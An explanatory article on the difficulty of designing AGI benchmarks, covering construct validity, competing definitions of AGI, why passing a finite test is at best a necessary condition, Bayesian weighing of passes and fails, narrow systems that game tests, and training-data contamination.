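# Why AGI Benchmarks Are Hard to Design: Gaming and Tests of Merely Necessary Conditions

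## What a benchmark score is supposed to show

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure an ability and compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that held a levelling rod at a reference height. Companies now publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and several provisions of the European Union's AI Act rely on benchmarks.

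Most benchmarks test a fairly narrow skill, such as summarising documents or writing code. People offer the results of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) benchmark as evidence of how close a system has come to the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. Whether a set of test questions can support such a broad conclusion depends on what a score shows.

### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into the phenomenon its makers want to measure, the task that stands in for it, the metric that turns answers into a number, and the claim people make from that number. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems such as this one, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of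 Language Models* (2022): Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so how many did she sell altogether? The metric is exact match, so only 72 counts as correct. The claim is that GSM8K is "useful for probing the informal reasoning ability of large language models", the text-generating programs behind chatbots. It comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced the set. They thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

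Exact match is easy to compute, but it doesn't check how a system reached its answer, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. Exact match can also reject a correct answer when the reference solution is wrong. One of the three sample problems in their paper concerns a party with 36 sodas, at which three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, leaving 14. The reference solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk and gives 11, so a system that did the sum correctly would be marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them.

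A language model gets its abilities from training data, the text and examples it learns from. Problems that were in the training data are a poor test of whether the model can solve new ones, so Cobbe and colleagues divided GSM8K into about 7,500 training problems and about 1,000 test problems. But they published both sets online, and anything public can end up in the training data of later models. Some benchmark makers guard against this with a private test set, which they withhold from the public and from developers. GSM8K has none, and Bean and colleagues recommend adding one.

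A score also depends on the harness, the software that controls a model's prompt, memory, tools and limits during a test. Cobbe and colleagues let their models use a calculator. They also had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and a second model, trained to judge solutions, pick the one to submit. This raised scores about as much as making the model thirty times larger.

The wording of the prompt can also affect the results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting model rankings with those in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with a mean correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order). On four others, where the model had to write a short answer in the right form, the correlation was 0.25. Desai and colleagues attribute the lower correlation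 to the prompts, because only the older study gave the models worked examples. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these correlations are rough.

Benchmarks also stop separating the best systems once they all score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation. Desai and colleagues had to drop four benchmarks because the top model barely beat the median one. A survey by Akhtar and colleagues, cited in Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), found that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, the older ones more often. How long this takes is hard to predict. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> parameters, some 57,000 times as many as the largest they tested, to solve 80% of GSM8K after ordinary training on its problems. But *TinyGSM* (2023) reported that a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 68.2% after training on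 artificial problems in GSM8K's style.

### Construct validity

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales. Unlike length and weight, reasoning has no agreed units, and a benchmark can measure it only indirectly. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality tests, and AI researchers have borrowed their idea of construct validity, which is the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability the test was designed to measure.

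Eriksson and colleagues retell a medical case that shows how much a score can differ from the ability it is supposed to measure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a model that detected collapsed lungs in X-ray images with high accuracy. Most of the positive images in its training data also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a collapsed lung, and the model was detecting the tube. Without the images that contained drains, its performance fell by over 20%. The original score was real, but it was poor evidence that the model could diagnose patients who had not yet been treated.

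Researchers divide construct validity into kinds according to the evidence that would support it. One kind, content validity, requires the tasks to represent all the important aspects of the ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from a no-calculator mathematics exam. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so good results would not show how well a model handles large ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this fault construct underrepresentation, a term from psychology. It also describes construct irrelevance, in which something other than the ability affects the score, as the chest drains did.

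Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance elsewhere or later. Doubts about it usually concern exams written for people. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do many other things that lawyers do, and the exam depends on that connection but doesn't test it. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns that the connection need not hold for a machine with the same score. David Rein, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, takes a similar view in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, though he says benchmark scores are reasonable for comparing models.

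Scores on tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Desai and colleagues applied both checks to the 48 benchmarks that survived their quality controls. Tests of reasoning ranked the models in similar orders, as they should. But tests of knowledge ranked them in much the same order, and the answers to individual questions gave little evidence that the tests measured two separate abilities. In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared subject did.

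Their clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may well pick John, but so may a model that is bad at reasoning. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ match their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

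The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret. The tests may fail to isolate the abilities they are named after, or those abilities may rise together in current models because better models are better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out such a general factor, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

Different checks can also give conflicting results. Zhu analysed twelve benchmarks on a public leaderboard, using the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional or multi-step computer work. These four did not form a separate statistical group, yet estimates of several underlying abilities predicted a model's scores on them slightly better than a single overall index did. That advantage reversed when Zhu switched to a different family of prediction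 methods, and the analysis included no measure of anyone's actual work. Even so, Zhu seems right to recommend that anyone claiming a benchmark is valid should state which check the claim rests on.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from six leading conferences, each of which introduced or substantially revised a benchmark for language models. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about two in five articles used a widely accepted definition. The reviewers found evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the articles, counting cases where the benchmark's makers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest have little basis for telling a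 real lead from noise.

These percentages are imprecise. In a sample of 46 articles each coded by two reviewers, agreement was moderate (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Neither limitation seems likely to change the overall picture.

### Four definitions of AGI

Disagreement over how to define AGI is an especially serious problem for benchmarks because the definition determines what a test must contain. Four definitions are common, and tests based on them would measure different things.

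The oldest of them comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who surveyed some seventy earlier definitions and distilled them, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Strictly, this is a definition of intelligence, which comes in degrees, and an AGI would be a system with a great deal of it. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter reject adding limits on time or other resources to the definition, so only success counts. Their mathematical version covers every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler ones, so nobody can run it directly as a test.

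In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new tasks. An AGI in this sense could learn any skill that a person can, about as efficiently as a person does. Chollet treats skill as only the product of intelligence because, with unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks while having almost no ability to handle new ones. A model that solves GSM8K after a million practice problems might therefore be less intelligent than one that scores a little lower after ten.

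*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. The list has ten broad categories, including reasoning, long-term memory and hearing, but no physical skills. Each category contributes 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

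OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Scientific American, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is narrower than the original meaning. Science News reports that the term first covered anything a human could do, including making coffee and fixing cars, and that people dropped the physical tasks as robotics fell behind the rest of computing.

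Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based purely on performance, but not under definitions based on human cognitive abilities or on skill acquisition. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so this is better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

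The same disagreement affects individual tests. Hendrycks and colleagues include a test in which the system hears two rhythms and has to say whether they are the same. It is worth 1% of the total score. They define AGI as a score of 100%, so a system that cannot tell rhythms apart is not an AGI, however good it is at everything else. Under the economic definition, the same failure is irrelevant. Most paid work doesn't involve rhythm, and a system that couldn't hear at all could still outperform people at most of it.

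### From the score to general intelligence

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes how researchers test a language model on a collection of benchmarks, often including GSM8K, and take the results as evidence for or against general intelligence. This involves two inferences, first from the score to the ability the benchmark's makers meant to measure, and then from that ability to general intelligence.

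A test can be sound for a modest claim and unsound for a larger one. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) traces this way of thinking to the psychologist Samuel Messick, for whom validity concerned the evidence and assumptions that link a measurement to its interpretation. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions. They want more clarity when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning", which is a much smaller step than extending it to general intelligence.

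The inference from score to ability fails when a system gets a high score by some means other than that ability, for instance because the answers were in its training data or because, like the X-ray model, it relied on an accidental clue. This is usually called gaming, though it need not involve any intent to cheat. The inference from ability to general intelligence can fail even when the score reflects real ability. A system might be able to do school mathematics and very little else, in which case it has met at most one requirement of general intelligence. New, secret questions would help against gaming, but they wouldn't reveal this system's narrowness, because it could solve them too.

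## Necessary and sufficient conditions for general intelligence

An ability is a necessary condition of general intelligence if every generally intelligent system has it, and a sufficient condition if every system that has it is generally intelligent. A system that lacks a necessary ability therefore cannot be generally intelligent. Passing a test can show that a system is an AGI only if the test measures a sufficient condition.

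A test that could settle whether a system is AGI would be useful. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that he named no definition, test or threshold. But there is a short argument that no test anyone could run would have settled whether he was right.

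### The designer's dilemma

The argument goes like this:

1. A usable test has a finite number of tasks, and its designers decide in advance what the tasks are and how to score them.
2. Once designers have specified a task, developers can build a system for that task alone.
3. So a narrow system, which can do little besides the test, may pass.
4. So passing is at best a necessary condition of general intelligence.

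A designer can try to prevent gaming by specifying less of the test in advance. But Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) warn in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that if researchers don't specify the system, its tasks and its surroundings well, others will struggle to repeat the experiment or compare results. They still recommend a deliberately loose challenge, with a few dozen related tasks in a setting drawn from a broad class, such as any preschool rather than one chosen beforehand. They admit that this is much less well specified than a chess contest.

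A test must be finite, so nobody can run Legg and Hutter's definition as a test, because it sets no such limit. Designers have more choice about how much of a test to reveal. In one scenario that Adams and colleagues describe, a system has to learn a wide range of video games, including some that its developers had never heard of before the competition. The developers could still build for video games as a class, since every game would have a screen, a controller and a score, but they couldn't build for one particular game. Any system that passed would therefore be less narrow than a program written for Pong.

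In principle, developers can build for whatever designers specify, if only because an imaginary machine could store a suitable reply to every possible input. In practice, the effort required varies enormously from test to test, and researchers disagree about which tests narrow methods could beat. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) write in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* that the only way to find out is to have a lot of people try really hard over a long period. Saying that a narrow system may pass a test is therefore safe but not very informative, since it is as true of a test that a student could beat in a weekend as of one that nobody will ever beat without building an AGI.

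A test that isn't a sufficient condition for general intelligence may not be a necessary one either. Adams and colleagues say their list of human competencies is most likely neither necessary nor sufficient. Making coffee was a necessary condition under the original meaning of AGI, but it isn't one under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out physical skills. A designer who claims that a test is a necessary condition must therefore argue separately that every generally intelligent system could pass it.

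### Chess

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. According to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, the strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter treated beating every human player as a sufficient condition for general intelligence. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the passage in which he says that some programs might come to beat anyone at chess, but that these would not be only chess programs. "They will be programs of general intelligence", Hofstadter wrote, and they might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry.

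IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and it had no interest in poetry. The most successful chess programs, as Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, explains, worked by searching a tree of possible moves and countermoves. People had turned the problem of playing chess into the much simpler problem of searching a tree, for which computational methods already existed. Adams and colleagues note that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming. Davis adds that it couldn't even answer elementary questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. (It won't, because bishops move diagonally.)

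Davis wrote just after Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in one match and before he lost a later one. He thought Hofstadter's prediction had already failed but that Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out where Deep Blue was weak and exploiting it. Davis argued that a reasoner who can do this is far more adaptable than one who can't, whatever happened in later matches. That may well be true, but if a machine can win without the power to abstract in this way, winning is poor evidence of that power. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter as later saying, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He thought we learn nothing from its success about how people play.

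Beating the world chess champion is not necessary for general intelligence either, since almost no human can do it. It appealed as a test because the best chess players seem to rely on planning, judgement and imagination, and nobody had yet seen anything play well without them.

### Inferring the method from the result

Roitblat argues that passing a test doesn't prove that a system is generally intelligent. The system could have found the right answers with test-specific methods, which work only for that test, or with test-general methods, which would also work elsewhere. Someone who argues "a generally intelligent system would pass this test; this system passed; therefore it is generally intelligent" commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Roitblat compares this to trying to work out who took the cookies from a jar when the only evidence is that they are missing.

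One of Roitblat's examples is WinoGrande, a benchmark of common sense based on an earlier set of puzzles about pronouns. In a typical puzzle, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. The reader must work out who "they" are. The puzzle's designers thought this would take common sense, because the two sentences are identical apart from one verb. But a program might get both right because "feared" occurs more often near "councilmen" in its training data and "advocated" more often near "demonstrators". Roitblat found ten models with accuracy above 85%, but one can't tell from that figure which method any of them used.

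Roitblat also imagines a way to beat ARC-AGI, Chollet's set of puzzles in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Developers could generate every grid pattern that fits the puzzles' constraints and pay people to label each one with the rules it might illustrate. A model trained on the labels would only reproduce rules that people had already worked out. Roitblat calls this scenario plausible, but that seems too generous. The largest grids have 30 rows and 30 columns, with ten possible colours for each cell, so each can be filled in 10<sup>900</sup> ways. The scheme would work only if the constraints ruled out nearly all of them, and he doesn't estimate how many would be left. His logical point doesn't depend on this scenario, because it requires only that there be some way to get the answers without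 the intended reasoning.

Roitblat accepts benchmarks where the task is the goal, such as reading X-ray images, because we don't much care how the computer does it. But the X-ray model that relied on chest drains did well on its test images, and its method still mattered a great deal for patients who had no drain yet. The method matters whenever people want to rely on a system in cases the test didn't cover, and claims of general intelligence are mostly about such cases.

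He is right that a pass doesn't prove general intelligence, but it doesn't follow that benchmarks have no value for inferring what caused a correct answer, as he claims. Scientists and doctors routinely infer causes from effects by asking how likely the effect would be under each possible cause. Missing cookies don't prove who took them, but they are a reason to suspect the child who was alone in the kitchen more than the one who was at school. Test results can support conclusions in the same way, and the strength of that support can be calculated from how likely the results would be under each explanation.

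### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that before a test we think a system has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent. Suppose also that a generally intelligent system would pass 95% of the time and any other system 50% of the time. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such systems, 100 are generally intelligent, and 95 of those pass. Of the other 900, 450 pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that a system is generally intelligent from 10% to about 17% (95 of 545 passes), and a fail lowers it to about 1% (5 of 455 fails).

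Now suppose that only 5% of the systems without general intelligence would pass. There are then 45 misleading passes instead of 450, and a system that passes has a 95 in 140 chance, or about 68%, of being generally intelligent. Passing is now much stronger evidence of general intelligence, even though the test is just as easy for a generally intelligent system as before.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answers in a form that makes the reason easier to see:

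odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate with general intelligence ÷ pass rate without it)

The odds start at 1 to 9. The ratio in brackets is 1.9 when half of the other systems pass and 19 when 5% of them do. A designer could also raise the ratio by ensuring that every generally intelligent system passes, but this would only increase those systems' pass rate from 95% to 100%. If half of the other systems still passed, the final probability would rise from about 17% to about 18%. A test's value as evidence for general intelligence therefore depends mostly on how often systems without general intelligence pass it.

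The starting probability matters too. A sceptic who starts at 1% would end at only about 16% after a pass on the better test, while someone who starts at 10% would end at 68%. Both would have reasoned correctly, so people can accept the same result and still disagree about AGI.

The hard part is estimating how often systems without general intelligence would pass. Chess shows how badly an informed guess can go wrong. Someone who shared Hofstadter's view in 1979 might have given a narrow program one chance in a thousand of beating every human player. By the same arithmetic, if that person had started with a 10% probability that Deep Blue was generally intelligent, they should have been 99% sure of it in 1997. Knowledge of how the machine worked made that conclusion absurd, and this is the kind of evidence Roitblat wants people to look at.

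The rate also depends on which systems people build, and it rises once a test becomes famous and developers start working towards it. A pass is stronger evidence of general intelligence when the system's developers had never seen the test, or anything like it, than when they built the system to pass it.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's current skill from how fast that skill grows, and thinks the growth rate is closer to what people mean by intelligence. Exams work better for people than for machines partly because people start life with roughly similar abilities, so a person who is very skilled by a certain age has probably learned quickly. Computers have no common starting point. A program can score high because its developers wrote the skill into it, and it may be unable to learn. Wang concludes that each test contributes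 some evidence about intelligence but no single test can settle the question.

### Why a fail can mislead

In the example above, a fail is more informative than a pass because it cuts the probability that the system is generally intelligent to about a tenth of what it was. But this assumes that a generally intelligent system would almost always pass. If an awkward interface meant that only 60% of generally intelligent systems would pass, while half of other systems still did, a fail would lower the probability only from 10% to about 8%.

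A test can hide an ability in many ways. The scoring may be wrong, as in the GSM8K problem about sodas, or the test may require a sense that the system doesn't have. Wang, who works on a reasoning system called NARS, complains that ARC is entirely visual and so doesn't suit his system. He has an interest in saying so, but the point is fair. A blind person would fail a test of coloured grids, and nobody would conclude that the person couldn't reason. Wang also says it would be pointless to test a highly intelligent robot on human problems if its sensors and limbs were completely unlike ours.

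Harnesses can have the same effect. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in Chollet's series, with standard harness software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Roitblat describes a medical example in which Goh and colleagues compared doctors who could use a language model with the model alone. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model alone, whereas the doctors wrote their own prompts in a few minutes. Roitblat thinks the study really compared a good prompt with hasty ones. If so, someone who had seen only the doctors' results would have underrated the model.

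However, he draws the opposite conclusion from the same case, that the prompt writers supplied part of the intelligence. He compares a model that gets this much help to a runner who drives most of a marathon and walks across the finish line. Both readings can be right, because a better harness may remove an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, or it may do part of the task for the system. Which reading applies depends on what the harness adds. If it only stops a model from losing its notes between moves, the earlier low score was misleading, but if it contains a strategy for the particular test, the later high score is misleading.

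A system that lacks an ability necessary for general intelligence is not generally intelligent, but failing a test is only evidence that the system lacks the ability. The system's defenders can nearly always blame the test's format. That explanation is credible if the system passes after someone changes the format without helping with the task itself.

### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once said he doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Researchers turned his remark into a test, which has become a well-known example of a task that seems to require general intelligence because it is so ordinary.

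Adams and colleagues give the fullest rules for the coffee test. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or flat whose occupant has agreed to the test but has no connection with its developers and no special knowledge of robotics. It has to knock or ring, explain why it is there, and go in once invited. Then it must find the kitchen, locate the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the occupant's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, and must ask about some of the details, but nobody may help it physically. It should also cope if it has knocked on the wrong door or isn't welcome, and it should know that a drip pot will work without its top but a percolator won't.

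They argue that the test would be "extremely difficult to cheat". Developers might give the robot a database of every coffee maker ever sold, but they could not afford to program the movements for each one because kitchens vary so much. The only reasonably economical approach, they say, would be to build a robot that could learn not only coffee making "but any similar domestic chore". A ten-year-old could make coffee in most homes after a week of practice.

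Even if the economic argument for the test's resistance to cheating is right, it supports a claim about housework rather than about the full breadth of human intelligence. A robot that could learn any domestic chore would be impressive, but it might still be unable to follow a legal argument or learn algebra.

Recent results from a household robot suggest that developers could build a robot that passes the coffee test by training it specifically for housework. In September 2026 the robotics company Figure said that its humanoid robot, running a neural network called Helix 2.5, had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were not in its training data. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robot completed whole tasks 56% of the time, against 9% for a similar network that had not been pretrained on recordings of human behaviour. These results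 are the company's own and have not been independently reviewed, and none of the three chores was making coffee. But if training for housework is enough to pass the test, systems without general intelligence would pass it quite often, and a pass would be weak evidence of general intelligence.

Other robots already make coffee without meeting the conditions of the test. In *The age of household robots might finally be here*, Jacobs describes Memo, a wheeled robot that fills, tamps and locks the filter of an espresso machine and serves the cup. Its developers train it on movements recorded from people doing household chores in sensor gloves. The demonstration took place in one kitchen in Mountain View, California, and did not test whether Memo could arrive at a stranger's house and find the coffee. This matters because developers who choose the setting can prepare for it. Playtech.ro's *Un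 robot umanoid de la Figure AI răspunde provocării lui Elon Musk* reports Elon Musk's allegation that many humanoid demonstrations are staged and rely on movements programmed beforehand. Figure replied with a 41-second video in which someone moves a table and the robot still retrieves an apple from it. That shows some ability to adapt, but the company chose what to film and publish.

### Goertzel and Wigmore on partial progress

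People who disagree about the best final test for AGI may still agree that several would be adequate. AGI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008) that it isn't so hard to tell when someone has achieved human-level AGI, but that judging the steps on the way is much subtler. Three years later, he and Jared Wigmore tried to explain why intermediate progress is harder to judge. They mention final tests such as the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in a text conversation, and one in which a robot must earn a university degree under the same rules as human students. But they couldn't find a test that would show whether a system was 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way to human-level AGI.

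Their four examples of possible tests are the coffee test, answering questions about a story, completing the primary-school reading curriculum, and learning to play an arbitrary video game. They observe that some researchers see each test as capturing the core of the AGI problem while others think a narrow program could game it, and they suspect that this disagreement is not a coincidence.

Their explanation begins with what they call cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together, such as different kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. They illustrate it with an imaginary AGI that has human-level intelligence when all ten of its components are present. With eight it is dramatically impaired, and with six or seven it may hardly be able to do anything. They think real systems would behave roughly like this, though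 they don't believe that there are exactly ten components or that only one set would work.

Cognitive synergy would be enough to make progress hard to see. Developers who had built six of the ten components would have done most of the work but have almost no results to show. Synergy alone would not, however, make test scores misleading about which system was best at a task.

Goertzel and Wigmore need a stronger hypothesis for that, which they call "tricky cognitive synergy." They call a property of a system "tricky" if its existence depends sensitively on the details of how the system is built. The hypothesis adds that, for any given task, some system much simpler than any six of the ten components does the task much better than those six would on their own. They suggest this might be true because components that have to cooperate may be harder to create than components that work alone. Such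 components may also have to be more complicated, because each must handle its interactions with the others as well as its own problems. Goertzel and Wigmore say this matches their experience with OpenCog, the AGI system they were working on.

If the hypothesis is true, then on any test, some narrow program will beat a partly complete AGI. Ranking systems by their scores would therefore put the narrow program ahead of the system that is closer to general intelligence. Poor intermediate results would also not be evidence that a project is on the wrong track. A partly built AGI has been compared to two-thirds of a human brain, which may not be much use either.

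That conclusion is convenient for people who are building an AGI and have few intermediate results to show. Goertzel and Wigmore anticipate this suspicion and say they would love to have a rigorous test of their progress. They also acknowledge that their argument is not a proof: "We haven't proved anything here, only made some qualitative arguments." They support the crucial claim about narrow rivals with two possible reasons and their impressions from one project.

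A year later Goertzel co-wrote a more optimistic paper with Adams and ten others. It says that if a system performed well on tasks covering 50 percent of a broad list of human competencies, in several different scenarios, its creators could claim very substantial progress, and that at 90 percent they would be almost there. The paper presents this as a rough, qualitative judgement. It also quotes a warning from Laird and Wray that fits the ten-component picture well: a design that meets some of the requirements for AGI may be impossible to extend to the rest.

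### Using many tests

In response to the 2011 essay, Russell Wallace objected that a single test is of little use because AGI is by definition about performing well at many different tasks. He argued that the only somewhat reliable measure would be a compound test made of many tasks. Tim Tyler proposed using many tests and having a machine generate them, as he said Shane Legg had already done. Goertzel copied part of this exchange into the essay's comments.

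The objection relies on the hypothesis's limited scope. Under tricky cognitive synergy, each task has a simple program that does it better than a partly complete AGI, but the program may be different for each task. Deep Blue would have beaten a partly complete AGI at chess but scored nothing on reading comprehension.

Goertzel replied that someone must decide how much each test counts, or from which distribution the machine draws its tests, and that different AGIs will score highest depending on the choice. This is true when each system is better than the other at some tasks, but if one system is at least as good as the other at everything, every weighting ranks them in the same order.

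In a more damaging reply to another commenter, he argued that if a test averages performance over many narrow tasks, developers can enter a "grab-bag of specialized programs", one for each task, and an AGI won't beat it until the AGI is rather advanced. Adams and colleagues call the same trick a "big switch statement", after the programming instruction that selects one of several pieces of code. Adding more known tests makes this more work for developers, but the trick can still succeed in principle.

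Richard Loosemore, another commenter, suggested looking at how a system acquired its skills. He would be interested in a coffee-making robot only if it could show a history of learning that led up to making coffee. This resembles Wang's later recommendation to measure how quickly a system's scores improve. Goertzel thought Loosemore's idea sensible but pointed out that developers could cheat on this too, by programming in the finished skill and having the system reveal it gradually.

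Goertzel thought the most promising kind of test would use a wide variety of qualitatively different tasks that no competitor knew in advance, so that developers could not assemble the right programs beforehand. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly on such a test until they were nearly complete, and that their scores would then jump and keep rising steadily.

### Models that improved on many tests at once

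Language models didn't develop as the essay suggests they would. A single model now takes tests of mathematics, general knowledge and social bias, and Desai and colleagues found that models that rank high on reasoning tests also tend to rank high on knowledge tests. A few of these skills even carry over to robots. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes HomeBody, a project in which researchers at Stanford and Caltech used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had promoted mainly as a model for operating computers, to direct a humanoid robot in a kitchen it had never seen. The robot gathered bags of coffee, threw away spoiled milk, and found someone's tablets in a drawer without being told where they were.

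HomeBody is a small demonstration with two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The researchers gave Astra five ready-made skills, such as gripping an object or opening a drawer. Astra chose what to do and where, while a laptop calculated the arm movements. Still, if models like Astra are partly complete general systems, they are strong evidence against the hypothesis in its full form, because they are useful for many things long before they can do everything. Under the hypothesis, a system with six of Goertzel and Wigmore's ten components should be good at almost nothing.

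A defender of the hypothesis could answer that a language model is a very large grab-bag, filled by training instead of by programmers, and not a partly complete AGI. Roitblat holds a similar view. He says that when a model solves story problems, its score measures the breadth of its training data and not the quality of its reasoning, because the data contained the same or similar problems. If he is right, nobody has yet tested a partly complete AGI, and the success of language models is not evidence against Goertzel and Wigmore's argument.

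But if this defence treats every system that does well before it is complete as a grab-bag, no result could count against the hypothesis. Its defenders need a way to recognise a partly complete AGI that doesn't depend on its doing badly. Goertzel's proposal for varied, unannounced tasks comes closest to providing one, because a grab-bag should fail at tasks that nobody prepared it for. A model that improved gradually on a wide range of such tasks, with no sudden jump, would be hard to reconcile with his prediction.

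The record of language models makes it unlikely that a partly complete general system must lose to a narrow one on every test. It is much weaker evidence against plain cognitive synergy, since a model could be good at many things and still be badly held back by one missing component, such as the ability to go on learning. Goertzel and Wigmore's point about narrow rivals still seems right for some individual tests. The small model in *TinyGSM* did well on GSM8K after training on imitations of the benchmark's problems, but it is clearly not a step towards general intelligence.

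## Test questions and answers in the training data

If the small model in *TinyGSM* had trained on GSM8K's real test problems instead of imitations, it could have remembered the answers and scored well with even less mathematical ability. Researchers call it contamination when a system gets information about a test's answers without using the ability being tested.

According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), test items get into training data when developers add them deliberately or collect web pages without checking what is on them. GSM8K's test answers have been online since 2021, and papers reprint benchmark questions as examples, so deleting a benchmark's own files from the training data wouldn't remove every copy.

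Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other after seeing the answer key. Contamination makes a high score weaker evidence of an ability because it raises the pass rate of systems that lack the ability. If recall alone would produce a 92%, the score shouldn't raise our opinion of the system. It shouldn't lower it either, because the student who saw the answer key may also be very good at the subject.

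### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to the remedy that each one defeats.

In direct contamination, the test items themselves are in the training data. The standard example is a GSM8K question on a web page that a company collected for training. Developers often look for such items by searching for the test's exact wording, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Yang and colleagues raised a fairly small model's performance to the level of GPT-4 by training it on reworded test items. A private test set prevents direct contamination as long as it stays private.

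Keeping a test set private doesn't prevent derivative contamination, in which a model has trained on the sources the questions were written from. Suppose researchers write a secret test of clinical genetics from published case reports. The reports are on the web, so a model can answer by recalling the gene given as the cause in each one. Angulo and colleagues think this problem is widespread in fields such as medicine and law, where experts must publish the right answers before anyone can write a test about them. Test designers can check whether their source documents are in the training data, or write questions that require several sources.

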